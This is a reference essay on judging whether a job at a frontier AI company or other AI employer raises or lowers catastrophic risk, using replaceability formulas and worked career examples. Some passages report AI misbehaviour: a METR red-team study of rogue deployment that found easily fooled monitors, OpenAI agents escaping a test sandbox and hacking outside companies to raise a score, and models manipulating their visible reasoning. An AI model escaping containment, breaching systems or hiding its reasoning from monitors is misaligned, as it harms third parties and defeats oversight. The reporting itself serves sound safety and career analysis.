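# Judging whether an employer raises or lowers catastrophic risk from AI: a reference for career decisions

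## The decision and the people who face it

People who want to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) often have to decide whether to work for an organisation that may add to that risk. The hardest cases are frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies employ many of the researchers who try to make AI safe, and they also build the systems those researchers worry about. People have to make the same judgement about nonprofits, evaluators and government bodies, because an organisation that tries to reduce the risk can still increase it.

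A machine-learning engineer who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe might have two job offers. A frontier AI company wants her for a team that trains models to follow instructions more reliably. She would work with very able colleagues on models that nobody outside the company has seen, for a high salary. An independent evaluator, which sells no models of its own, wants her to test other organisations' models for dangerous behaviour. The evaluator is smaller, pays less and needs the companies' cooperation to do its tests.

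People facing this decision have both left and joined AI companies. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, explained why he was leaving for METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. Ten months earlier, Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced that he was leaving a funder of AI safety work to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. As Wiblin (2026) points out in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, most people who worry about AI cannot work on the problem full time, so they don't have this choice. Those who have it include engineers, security specialists, policy researchers, recruiters and salespeople.

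### What they are worried about

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that AI systems cause harm so great that society might not recover, with human extinction as the extreme case. One route is loss of control. The leading companies aim to build systems much smarter than any human, and Benton fears that such systems could have different aims from their overseers and abilities that nobody can effectively constrain. Humanity could then permanently lose control over its future. Another route is misuse, in which someone steals or gets access to a powerful model and uses it to attack computer networks or help make a biological weapon.

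Well-informed people disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who managed Benton at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Rohin Shah, who heads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, is less pessimistic. He finds no compelling argument that AI systems will by default end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's, according to an interview summary that appeared alongside *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant*, a post by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. But he finds the outcome plausible enough to justify a lot of effort to avert it, and he has worked on the problem since 2017. A person can therefore face this decision without believing that disaster is likely.

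### Safety work and capabilities work

Safety work aims to make AI systems less likely to cause a catastrophe. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), testing, security and governance. The main effect of capabilities work is to make AI systems more powerful or to make powerful systems arrive sooner.

The engineer's offer from the company shows why the two kinds of research are hard to separate. A model that follows instructions reliably is easier to control and is also a better product. 80,000 Hours' review of such jobs, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers widely regard it as an alignment technique, but it has also arguably sped up the whole field, because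 more people adopt and build on a model that does what they want. In an earlier version, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, 80,000 Hours called the distinction between the two kinds of research "extremely fuzzy" and conceded that the field had a rather poor record of predicting which research would later help safety.

Some distinctions still hold despite this fuzziness. In the current version, 80,000 Hours judges that scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power, speeds up the arrival of very powerful AI the most. It judges that work done after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model or building applications on it, contributes less, though good products attract investment that pays for faster progress later. That ranking dates from 2024 and should now be treated with some caution. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) reviewed the leading companies'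 vacancies in March 2026 for *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* and found Anthropic hiring several people to build practice environments in which models learn new abilities by trial and error. OpenAI was recruiting researchers for similar methods. This kind of training usually comes after the main run, and its stated purpose is to add capabilities.

One organisation does both kinds of work for practical reasons. Safety researchers want to study the strongest models, and the frontier companies own those models and the computing power to run experiments on them. The companies have to sell products to pay for the models and computing power. Denain and Hutcheson found that sales and related roles made up 31% of open positions at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, while research of every kind made up 12% and 7%. Shares of vacancies are a poor guide to the existing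 staff, and a single listing may lead to ten hires or to none, but they give an idea of how varied the jobs at one company are. The 80,000 Hours job board lists only some of these jobs. In November 2026 it carried 39 openings at Anthropic and 28 each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all under the label "AI safety, policy & security roles only".

### Kinds of employer

The engineer has more than two places to look. The table sorts the main employers by what they do.

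| Kind of employer | Main activity | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | Build and sell the most capable general models, and research their safety | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
| Other AI firms | Apply AI in products such as medical tools, or supply chips and computing | Nvidia, Apple, Amazon |
| Safety nonprofits | Research how to make AI safe, or train people to do so | Redwood Research, FAR AI, Alignment Research Center |
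| Independent evaluators | Test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour | METR, Apollo Research |
| Government institutes | Test models and advise or regulate on the public's behalf | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Think tanks | Research policy for governments and companies | RAND, GovAI, Center for Security and Emerging Technology |
| Academic groups | Do research and train students | Groups at MIT, Cambridge and UC Berkeley |

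The categories overlap. METR is both a nonprofit and an evaluator, and a large technology firm can become a frontier developer if it spends enough.

Evaluators are probably the least familiar of these employers, and one of METR's projects is a fair example of the work in the engineer's second offer. METR placed a tester, David Rein, inside Anthropic for three weeks to imagine he was a malicious version of Claude and work out how to start a "rogue deployment", in which an AI system pursues goals of its own without the company noticing. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also took part in the wider study. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity for minimal rogue deployments. Rein found monitoring systems that a model could easily fool, but he also found that the models were too inept at key steps to do meaningful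 damage yet. METR could hardly have learned this without the companies' cooperation, so an evaluator's independence has practical limits.

### How the question arose

Anthropic came out of a dispute of this kind. In 2021 seven OpenAI staff members left to found it, and 80,000 Hours connects their departure with differences over safety. From then on, someone who worried about AI and wanted to work at a frontier company had to compare companies that all said they shared that worry.

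In June 2023, 80,000 Hours published its review of jobs at leading AI companies. Its recommendation was "it's complicated", since such a job might be the best thing some readers could do and very harmful for others to take. It thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety" but was not confident enough to say which of them people should join. It regarded work that broadly advances AI capabilities as probably harmful, but thought many such roles, especially junior ones, would do no harm and could even be beneficial.

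The August 2024 rewrite kept the words "it's complicated" but was more cautious almost everywhere else. 80,000 Hours had originally written that "many roles" had a high potential to reduce risk, and changed this to "some". It removed the chance to shape a company's approach to safety from the list of advantages, and advised against making influence over a company's culture a main reason to join. It also added a warning to the drawbacks that money and social pressure can cloud a person's judgement. The largest change was to the list of jobs to avoid. In 2023 the list covered some technical work, such as making the training of very large models more efficient, along with marketing, commercialisation and fundraising. The 2024 list added design, communications, human resources, sales and operations.

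In September 2026 the review still gave August 2024 as the date of its last substantial update. In July 2026 the manager of 80,000 Hours' job board announced, in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), that the board would stop listing senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. He thought it quite plausible that AI would transform the world within five years. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells people who work at a frontier company, or soon will, that they have expertise and influence "that may disappear soon". *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the wide public attention drawn in September by a researcher's resignation from Anthropic over the risk of extinction. 80,000 Hours now sees more urgency, but its detailed guidance on these companies is more than two years old. The review's reasoning has aged better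 than its facts about particular firms, which a reader in late 2026 would have to check again.

### What the review recommends

80,000 Hours favours jobs that aim directly at the largest risks. These include technical safety research, some governance research and advocacy, and designing company rules for releasing models safely. They also include information security, especially protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Operations staff who help a safety team work with the rest of the company may also do good.

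Most jobs at a frontier company fall outside this group. 80,000 Hours judges that their main effect is to make the company more successful and bring very powerful AI closer. It advises people to avoid these jobs unless they trust the company's leadership and structure enough to "feel awesome" about its being a force for good. It also says that anyone who takes one should understand the risks very well, resist social pressure better than most people, and be financially and psychologically ready to leave.

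The engineer cannot simply look up her offer in these lists, because training models to follow instructions may be alignment research or product development, depending on what the team studies, whether it publishes and what the company does with the results. She also has to decide how far to trust the adviser. The review draws on three surveys of people whom 80,000 Hours regards as experts, so it reports informed opinion rather than measurements. 80,000 Hours also warns that many of the considerations "remain highly debated". The adviser discloses in a footnote that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president. This does not show that the advice is biased, but someone weighing an offer from Anthropic would want to know it.

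### Three questions in one

"Should I work there?" contains at least three questions: is the organisation good for the world, would my work there be good, and is it permissible for me to do it? People often answer one and believe they have answered all three.

This report judges whether the organisation is good for the world by its net effect, which is the total change in catastrophic risk from its helpful and harmful work, compared with a world without it. If a company's safety research cut the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points and its other work raised it by three, its net effect would be to raise the risk by one point. Nobody has figures that precise, and often people cannot tell even whether the net effect is good or bad, which is called sign uncertainty. Someone who thinks that a company's effect lies anywhere between two points less risk and three points more has sign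 uncertainty, and so doesn't know whether helping the company grow would do good or harm. Someone who thinks that the company adds between one and ten points has a wider range but no sign uncertainty, because any effect in that range would make helping the company grow a mistake.

The value of a job can differ from the value of the organisation. 80,000 Hours thinks that people in roles aimed at specific dangers can reduce risk even inside a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. It guesses that securing powerful systems against theft is useful however responsible the company is, whereas the value of a communications job depends heavily on what the company is like. Conversely, a job at a good organisation can achieve little, as when an engineer joins an excellent evaluator and spends two years repeating tests that others have already done. The value of a job also depends heavily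 on who would otherwise have taken it.

Whether a job is permissible is a separate question, because some people hold that certain harmful acts are wrong even when they lead to a better result. In 2023, 80,000 Hours asked whether it might be impermissible to take a job that causes serious harm, even if the person thinks the job is good on balance. It said it was "really unclear" how jobs that advance AI capabilities fit into its framework for such cases. It guessed that it was right to recommend these jobs sometimes, but said it could easily change its mind.

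When two people disagree about an offer, it helps to look for a crux, a belief that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. If the engineer would accept the company's offer if she believed the company would halt training when its own tests showed danger, and refuse it if she didn't, that belief is a crux. Her forecast of when very powerful AI will arrive is not a crux if she would choose the evaluator whether it came in three years or in thirty, even if the forecast matters a great deal to her.

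## What one employee changes

An employee can change the risk of a catastrophe through her own output, as when a tester finds a dangerous ability in a model before its release. She also helps her employer succeed, which makes the world safer or more dangerous depending on whether the company as a whole lowers or raises the risk. Part of this would have happened without her, because the company would probably have hired somebody else. And by taking the job she gives up another one. A simple formula puts these considerations together:

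Value of taking the job = (1 − r) × (d + b) − A

Here d is the reduction in risk from the role's own output, and b is the effect of making the company more successful, which is positive if that success lowers the risk and negative if it raises it. Replaceability, r, is the share of the employee's output that the next candidate would have produced anyway. A is the value of her best alternative job, also corrected for replaceability. If the result is negative, she should take the alternative, even if the job would do some good.

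The unit in this section is a one-in-a-million change in the chance of a catastrophe, which the post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* calls a "microdoom". If the chance is 10%, a reduction of one unit brings it down to 9.9999%. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that reduction is equivalent on average to saving 8,000 lives, according to the post.

### Two jobs at one company

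Suppose a frontier AI company makes offers to a safety researcher and a sales manager, and neither knows whether the company's success is good for the world. By helping the company succeed, each would reduce the risk by 4 units if its success is good (b = +4) or add 4 units if it isn't (b = −4). If p is the probability that b is positive, the expected value of b is 4p − 4(1 − p) = 8p − 4. Half of what either of them does would have happened anyway, so r = 0.5. These figures are illustrative.

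The researcher's own output reduces the risk by 10 units, and her best alternative is worth 4. The value of her job is 0.5 × (10 + 8p − 4) − 4, which simplifies to 4p − 1. The sales manager's own output has no direct effect on the risk, and his best alternative is worth 1. The value of his job is 0.5 × (0 + 8p − 4) − 1, which simplifies to 4p − 3.

| | Safety researcher | Sales manager |
|---|---|---|
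| Risk reduced by own output (d) | 10 | 0 |
| Effect of the company's success (b) | +4 or −4 | +4 or −4 |
| Replaceability (r) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best alternative (A) | 4 | 1 |
| Value of taking the job | 4p − 1 | 4p − 3 |
| Worth taking if p exceeds | 25% | 75% |

Anyone who puts p between 25% and 75% should advise the researcher to accept and the sales manager to decline. At 40%, for example, the research job is worth 0.6 of a unit more than her alternative, while the sales job is worth 1.4 units less than his. So a person who puts p at 40%, and therefore believes the company probably makes the world more dangerous, can join its safety team without contradicting herself.

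Real roles also differ in b, which the example holds fixed. 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone worried about AI should take roles that advance capabilities, and published the 11 replies as *Anonymous advice*. One contributor singled out fundraising for an AI company, and publicity that creates hype about its results, as jobs that advance capabilities a great deal and teach little that is useful in safety work. Another judged technical work by whether it removes a bottleneck to very powerful AI, such as the inefficiency of training large models, and told students not to worry because most student projects matter very little. The larger b is, the more the researcher's decision depends on her view of the company. If b were only 1 unit either way, she should accept whatever she thought of her employer, but if it were 20 units, p would have to exceed 45%.

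A company's safety team can have a large d because of what its members can access. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, written by someone about to join such a team, lists unreleased models, large amounts of computing power and a quick way to apply findings to the systems they concern. An outside researcher depends on somebody at the company reading the work and acting on it. But the writer expects most employees to speed up an existing line of research, and points out that most of the promising lines began outside the companies. Some researchers argue that a few safety-minded staff can do a lot of good even in a careless company, by adding cheap safeguards that nobody else there would bother with.

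An applicant can only forecast d, and the role may change. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other ones. OpenAI broke up a team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved its biological and cyber work into the teams that build the systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. That may put the analysis where engineers can use it, but people who joined to assess risks on a separate team now have a different job.

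Some people reject the distinction between roles altogether. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* always answers "No" when asked whether to work at a frontier lab, arguing that the labs mainly produce research that hastens superhuman machines and that none is on track to make them safe. In the formula, this means that b is negative for everyone and large enough to outweigh d. If the researcher were certain that helping the company did harm, only 2 units of harm would cancel the job's advantage over her alternative, even though her own output was worth 10.

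### Would somebody else have done the work?

A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations adds fewer than 100 to the number of lives saved, because another surgeon would have done many of the operations if she had chosen a different career. 80,000 Hours used this argument in its early years, sometimes as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. The argument looks strong for frontier AI companies, which attract a great many applicants. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* suggests that far more people want to work even on these companies' safety teams than the companies can hire, and that the next candidate may or may not be much worse.

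80,000 Hours apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) for having sometimes presented the replaceability argument too simply. The argument establishes that a worker's true effect is smaller than it appears, but not how much smaller, and even half of a large harm is large. In its current review of jobs at frontier companies, 80,000 Hours gives replaceability little weight. An offer is some evidence that the person would do the work better than whoever came next, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent. 80,000 Hours also thinks that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor.

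The formula partly supports this. As long as r is below 1, it shrinks a job's effect without changing its sign, so it can't turn a harmful job into a good one (whether being replaceable excuses the harm is a separate moral question). It also cancels out of a comparison between two equally replaceable jobs. The researcher's alternative was worth 8 before the correction and 4 after it. If the same r applied to both jobs, she would break even at 25% whatever r was.

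Replaceability matters a lot, though, when it differs between the two jobs. Suppose the engineer with offers from a frontier company and an evaluator has the same numbers as the researcher, except that the company has many similar candidates and r there is 0.8. Even if she were certain that the company's success was good, its job would be worth 0.2 × 14, or 2.8 units, compared with 4 for the evaluator's. She may never estimate r precisely, but she should try to find out which employer would have more trouble filling the post.

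The number of applicants is a poor guide to how much better the best one is than the next. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) used a spreadsheet to draw imaginary applicants at random. When ability followed a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between the best and second-best applicant shrank as the pool grew, and levelled out at about 0.3 standard deviations. When ability followed a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are far better than the rest, the gap widened, because a larger pool is more likely to contain somebody exceptional. Errors in judging applicants made the gaps smaller. The author didn't know which distribution real jobs follow. He suspected large differences among top researchers, but had seen evidence that output is normally distributed even in complex jobs such as medicine.

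His result for bulk hiring is probably more relevant to companies that are growing fast. In the log-normal model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. If a company makes ten offers and one person declines, the eleventh applicant gets the job. Someone who just made the list is therefore easy to replace, while the best of the ten may still be far better than the eleventh.

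Whether the eleventh candidate gets in depends on how the employer recruits. *Slot hiring vs bar hiring* distinguishes employers that fill a set number of positions, and pass a declined offer to the next candidate, from employers that hire everyone above a threshold. When someone declines an offer from the second kind, the employer ends up with one fewer person. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that he says expands as fast as it can find people able to do the work. An applicant can ask what the employer would do if she declined, but the answer will be incomplete because thresholds change. A commenter on Kuhn's post expected a firm's threshold to rise slowly as more people entered the industry, which would offset part of each newcomer's effect.

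Economists have a standard way to describe that offset. When one more person is willing to do a kind of work, wages fall very slightly, firms hire a little more and some other workers go elsewhere. The expected number of extra jobs is

e_d / (e_s + e_d)

where e_d measures how strongly firms' hiring responds to wages and e_s how strongly the supply of workers does. If the two are equal, one more worker creates half a job, which corresponds to the r of 0.5 in the worked cases. If firms respond three times as strongly as workers, the answer is three quarters. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, in a comment on Kuhn's post, put the usual range at 0.2 to 0.8.

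80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* puts the figure near zero for professions with a fixed number of training places, and near one for specialised posts that employers struggle to fill. It is probably below a half where workers can easily move to other industries. On this reasoning, a sales manager, who could sell almost any software, is more replaceable than an alignment specialist. But these are informed guesses, since economists have rarely measured the two responses for a single industry.

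The evidence is better on how hard it is to replace existing employees. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, compared about 34,000 small German firms in which a worker had died unexpectedly with similar firms that had no death that year. The dead workers' colleagues earned about 0.6% more in the following year and became more likely to stay. Their pay should not have changed if firms could easily hire substitutes. Using a model fitted to these results, the economists estimated that replacing a worker cost between 65% and 278% of the worker's annual salary, with higher costs where few people had the right skills. The firms had fewer than 30 employees, so the figures don't carry over to a frontier AI company. Still, the results suggest that an employee with several years in a specialised post is harder to replace than she was as an applicant.

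The formula also leaves out what the rejected candidate does instead. If the engineer narrowly beats another safety researcher to the company's post, he may join the evaluator in her place, and whatever he achieves there is part of her effect. *Replaceability with differing priorities* adds that he may care about different things than she does. Her taking the post costs the safety field nobody if he does safety work elsewhere, but if he goes off to improve advertising software, the field has one person fewer than if she had joined the evaluator and left the post to him.

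### One researcher among six thousand

A related argument is that so many people already do capabilities work that one more makes no difference. A contributor to *Anonymous advice* estimated the effect using attendance at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Around 6,000 authors attended in 2021, so one more researcher increases the total by 1/6,000. The contributor thought the knowledge and influence a safety-minded person could gain from such work would probably matter much more.

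But 1/6,000 of a large harm may still be large. If all capabilities research adds 10 percentage points (100,000 units) to the chance of a catastrophe, an equal share for each of 6,000 researchers is about 17 units. That is more than the 10 units of good that the safety researcher does in the worked case. If half the work would have happened anyway, each share falls to about 8 units. The same arithmetic applies to safety work, where people don't usually take a small share to mean that one more researcher is pointless.

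An equal share is also unrealistic. Another contributor thought that most academic research in machine learning does little to bring very powerful AI closer, so a person who helps train the largest models belongs to a much smaller group and has a larger share. If only 1,000 people did the work that mattered, the average share would be 100 units. A third contributor argued that the best researchers and engineers each account for a large part of total progress. But computing power and money also drive progress, which reduces each person's share, and an additional researcher may add less than the average one if others have already picked the most productive projects.

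The NeurIPS argument, which excludes large companies and funders, depends more on its author's belief that speeding up powerful AI today does little harm to safety. Another contributor held the opposite, giving the example of an alignment problem that takes 20 years to solve without very powerful AI to study and 10 years with it. If humanity could survive only five years after building such AI, researchers would have to start well before it arrived, and bringing the date forward would take away time they needed.

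### Career capital

The contributor who made the NeurIPS argument was counting on what the researcher would do later. Career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, reputation and savings that make later work more effective, needs its own term in the formula:

Value of taking the job = (1 − r) × (d + b) − A + C

C is the extra good that a person can do later because she took this job rather than the alternative. If the evaluator would have taught the engineer as much as the company, C is zero, however much she learns. The factor (1 − r) doesn't apply to C, because she keeps her skills whether or not somebody else could have done the work.

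C is most likely to dominate early in a career. A junior employee's direct effects, good and bad, are usually small, and she has a long time to use what she learns. 80,000 Hours thinks career capital can then matter more than direct impact. One contributor to its collection argued that even if capabilities work is fairly harmful, a junior person's gain in skills probably does more good than her work does harm. For a senior engineer who is close to a breakthrough in training efficiency, d and b are likely to be much larger than C. C is also smaller if very powerful AI is only a few years away. Savings may be an exception, since *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* suggests they could matter more than usual if AI is about to make human intellectual work obsolete.

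Career capital does no good until the person uses it. At a p of 50%, the sales manager's job is worth 1 unit less than his alternative, so C has to exceed 1. If his experience would add 5 units to a later job in safety, and he has a one in five chance of ever taking such a job, C is exactly 1 and he only breaks even. The contributor who favoured junior roles also warned of people who stay in comfortable capabilities jobs, keep getting promoted and never get round to the safety work they had planned.

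C can be negative. Governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone from a frontier company, especially if she still owns shares in it. 80,000 Hours is wary of doing some harm now to do more good later, because people can use that reasoning to justify unethical acts. It doesn't rule this out, but it advises people to try hard to build the same skills elsewhere.

### Putting numbers on a safety career

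Nobody has measured d. People have tried to derive it from assumptions about the whole field, and their answers vary widely. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* contains three models, which its author calls extremely naive and which assume a risk above 20%. In the first and simplest, the field grows from 350 people to 10,000 and cuts the risk by 10 percentage points, so each additional career is worth about 10 units. In the second, an ideal workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 points, and each doubling of the field up to that size helps equally. The next career is then worth 49 units, but only about 16 if the field already has 1,100 people, a more recent estimate. In the third, a tenth of the people achieve 90% of the impact, so the median career is worth 31 units and the average one 286. At least nine in ten people achieve less than that average.

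A first-year university student choosing between safety research and entrepreneurship built a much more cautious calculator. It starts from a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe and a research career of 3.6 years, from graduation in 2029 until very powerful AI arrives in about 2033. The student's output starts at 0.3 times that of an average researcher and rises with experience, so the whole career produces 1.7 average researcher-years of work, out of a field total of about 15,000. The student assumed that 70% of this work would have happened anyway, and that each doubling of all the research done so far cuts the risk by 5%.

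Multiplying these inputs gives a few hundredths of a unit for a whole career, hundreds of times less than the lowest figure from the other models. The career still looks very valuable because the calculator counts about 90 billion present and future people. The student would have to donate an average of $5.1 million a year to effective global health charities to do as much good.

The 5% is a guess based on an internet forum comment that suggested 5% to 10%, and the student admits that no measurement supports it. If current research turns out to be useless for future systems, the true figure is close to zero, and so is the value of the career. By the student's account, the whole field might reduce the risk by 0.03 percentage points or by 3, depending almost entirely on this number. A reader also pointed out that the calculator leaves out the possibility that safety research does harm.

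The engineer is choosing between two jobs in AI safety and so needs to know only the size of d relative to b and A, whereas someone deciding between safety research and donating to charity needs to know its absolute size. If all three were a hundred times smaller, the researcher's threshold would still be 25%. But a lower estimate of what safety research achieves would reduce d and A without reducing b. Halving both would raise the threshold to 37.5%. If safety research achieved nothing, the threshold would be 50%, and the researcher's decision would depend entirely on whether the company's success was good for the world.

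## Whether a frontier company raises or lowers risk

The sales manager's decision, and to a lesser extent the safety researcher's, depended on p, the probability that the company's success is good for the world. To estimate p, a person has to compare a world where the company exists to one where it doesn't. The world without it is hard to picture, because the company's people, money and customers would still exist. If nobody had founded Anthropic, some of its engineers would probably work for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and some of its safety researchers would work at nonprofits. Its investors would have put some of their money into other AI companies, and those companies would have one fewer competitor.

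These substitutions shrink the company's benefits as well as its harms. In an invented example, a company seems to bring very powerful AI forward by six months, each month of acceleration adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, and the company's safety research removes 0.5 points. The company then seems to raise the risk by 0.1 points. But if rivals would have caused four of the six months of acceleration anyway, and its researchers would have done half of their work elsewhere, the company's acceleration adds only 0.2 points and its research removes 0.25, so it lowers the risk slightly. If rivals would have caused only two of the months, it raises the risk by 0.15 points. Nobody can observe how much of the acceleration rivals would have caused, yet that amount can determine whether the company raises or lowers the risk.

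An applicant needs an even narrower comparison, between the existing company and a slightly stronger version of it, because that is the difference her work would make. Anthropic's founding in 2021 may have sped up the race by adding a strong competitor, but closing it today might mainly send its customers to less careful companies. Someone could therefore regret that the company was founded and still want it to do well.

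Carlsmith pictured today's AI industry with and without Anthropic and felt worse about the version without it. He cautioned in footnotes that this exercise requires imagining what all of Anthropic's current staff would be doing instead, and that it might mislead because the company has drawn in so many safety researchers.

### Acceleration and the race

A frontier company brings powerful AI closer by paying for research, attracting investment and showing others what is possible. 80,000 Hours considers this a very strong argument against working for one. It thinks progress at one company may also speed up the others, through leaks, shared findings and the incentive to race. But it points out that companies compete for the same chips, staff and investment, so one company's growth may partly reduce another's.

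Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives figures on how fast the company now works. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, let them produce about four times as much. In a fixed test of speeding up the code that trains a small AI model, Claude's average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

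Anthropic clearly works much faster than it used to, but its rivals have similar tools, so this doesn't show that the world will get powerful AI much sooner because Anthropic exists. The events of summer 2026 are better evidence. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government restricted two new Anthropic models and then, within about two months, made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials found similar capabilities in it. If a rival is only a couple of months behind, removing the leader would delay the frontier by months rather than years. However, OpenAI may have moved that fast because Anthropic was competing with it.

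*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses customers and influence to the rest, so each of them keeps going. A strong new competitor makes this worse because the other companies then stand to lose more by being cautious.

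Frontier companies do sometimes pause training after an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic also took steps to pause training while it investigated its own incidents. But on August 28, about five weeks after disclosing the breach, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time. A pause of a few weeks after an embarrassing accident is some evidence of restraint, but much less than a safety-minded employee would hope for.

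Some people think a company should leave the AI race because it should act as it wishes every company would act. Carlsmith rejected this argument for Anthropic. Some of Anthropic's competitors say they will press ahead whatever anyone else does, so its example would not change their behaviour.

### Safety research on the strongest models

The main benefit frontier companies offer is research on models that outsiders can't study. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents worked on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. Humans still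 chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

The method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models. This weakens the result, but it also supports doing safety research at a frontier company, because methods that work on small models may fail on large ones and somebody has to test them there. OpenAI's experience is similar. Its main method for checking whether a model has learnt the right values is to read the model's written reasoning as it works on a task. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reports in *An Alien Mind* that the company can rely on this less and less with its newest models, partly because they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. An outside researcher without access to those models could hardly have discovered this.

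Strong models can also help with defence. Anthropic says that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Pachocki thinks the need for such defences is the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, though he warns against using it to excuse recklessness. A company deserves less credit for these defences if its own progress made the attacks possible sooner.

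Critics object that safety research also makes AI more powerful. Pachocki largely agrees about the facts. He describes OpenAI's concrete progress on alignment and monitoring as "very intertwined" with general progress in AI. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* raises a different objection, that if no law requires safety measures, careful companies adopt them and slow down, while reckless companies ignore them and pull ahead. Companies with better AI also improve it faster, so the reckless ones are more likely to end up in the lead.

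A single technique can hardly do both kinds of harm. If it makes a product better, as learning from human feedback did, even a reckless company will adopt it, and the worry is that it will speed up the field. If it is expensive or slows work down, and brings in no customers, it won't speed up the field, but rivals have little reason to copy it. A researcher can ask which of these describes her project. A technique of the second kind won't do much good outside her own company unless regulation pushes rivals to adopt it.

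### Standards and regulation

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that sets out which safeguards the company will have in place before it trains or releases more dangerous models. Within about a year OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own frameworks, and 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced them. This is probably the best evidence that rivals copy good practice, although the two companies may have had other reasons, such as pressure from governments.

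However, a safety policy may be harder to follow than to write. Several outside experts told Fortune that OpenAI's models may have crossed the "critical" threshold in its framework when they hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it could build better controls. It has not confirmed whether the models reached that level. Companies have also revised their frameworks, which limits the benefit of one company copying another's. Bad practices can spread the same way. 80,000 Hours warns that an irresponsible company can make disregard for safety seem normal across the industry.

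Frontier companies also influence the law. 80,000 Hours says they played an important part in the 2023 US executive order on safe AI, which the next administration revoked. It also sees a conflict of interest when companies help write rules for themselves and their competitors. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) expects AI companies to lobby for open markets and against rules that restrict them, as other technology companies do.

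*Pacing the Frontier* partly supports both views. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of his co-founders among the signatories, along with senior scientists at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Altman said that OpenAI helped to shape the wording. Companies that only wanted to avoid restrictions would be unlikely to let so many senior people sign. But the signatories asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development, and asked no company to slow down now. Their companies have not had to give anything up so far. Peter Wildeford, who heads policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that many signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause.

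### Warnings from a builder

In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, but the Trump administration became a gatekeeper for new models only in 2026. Axios traces this to April 7, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Officials seem to have responded more to a demonstrated ability than to expert opinion, and only a company with such a model could have demonstrated it.

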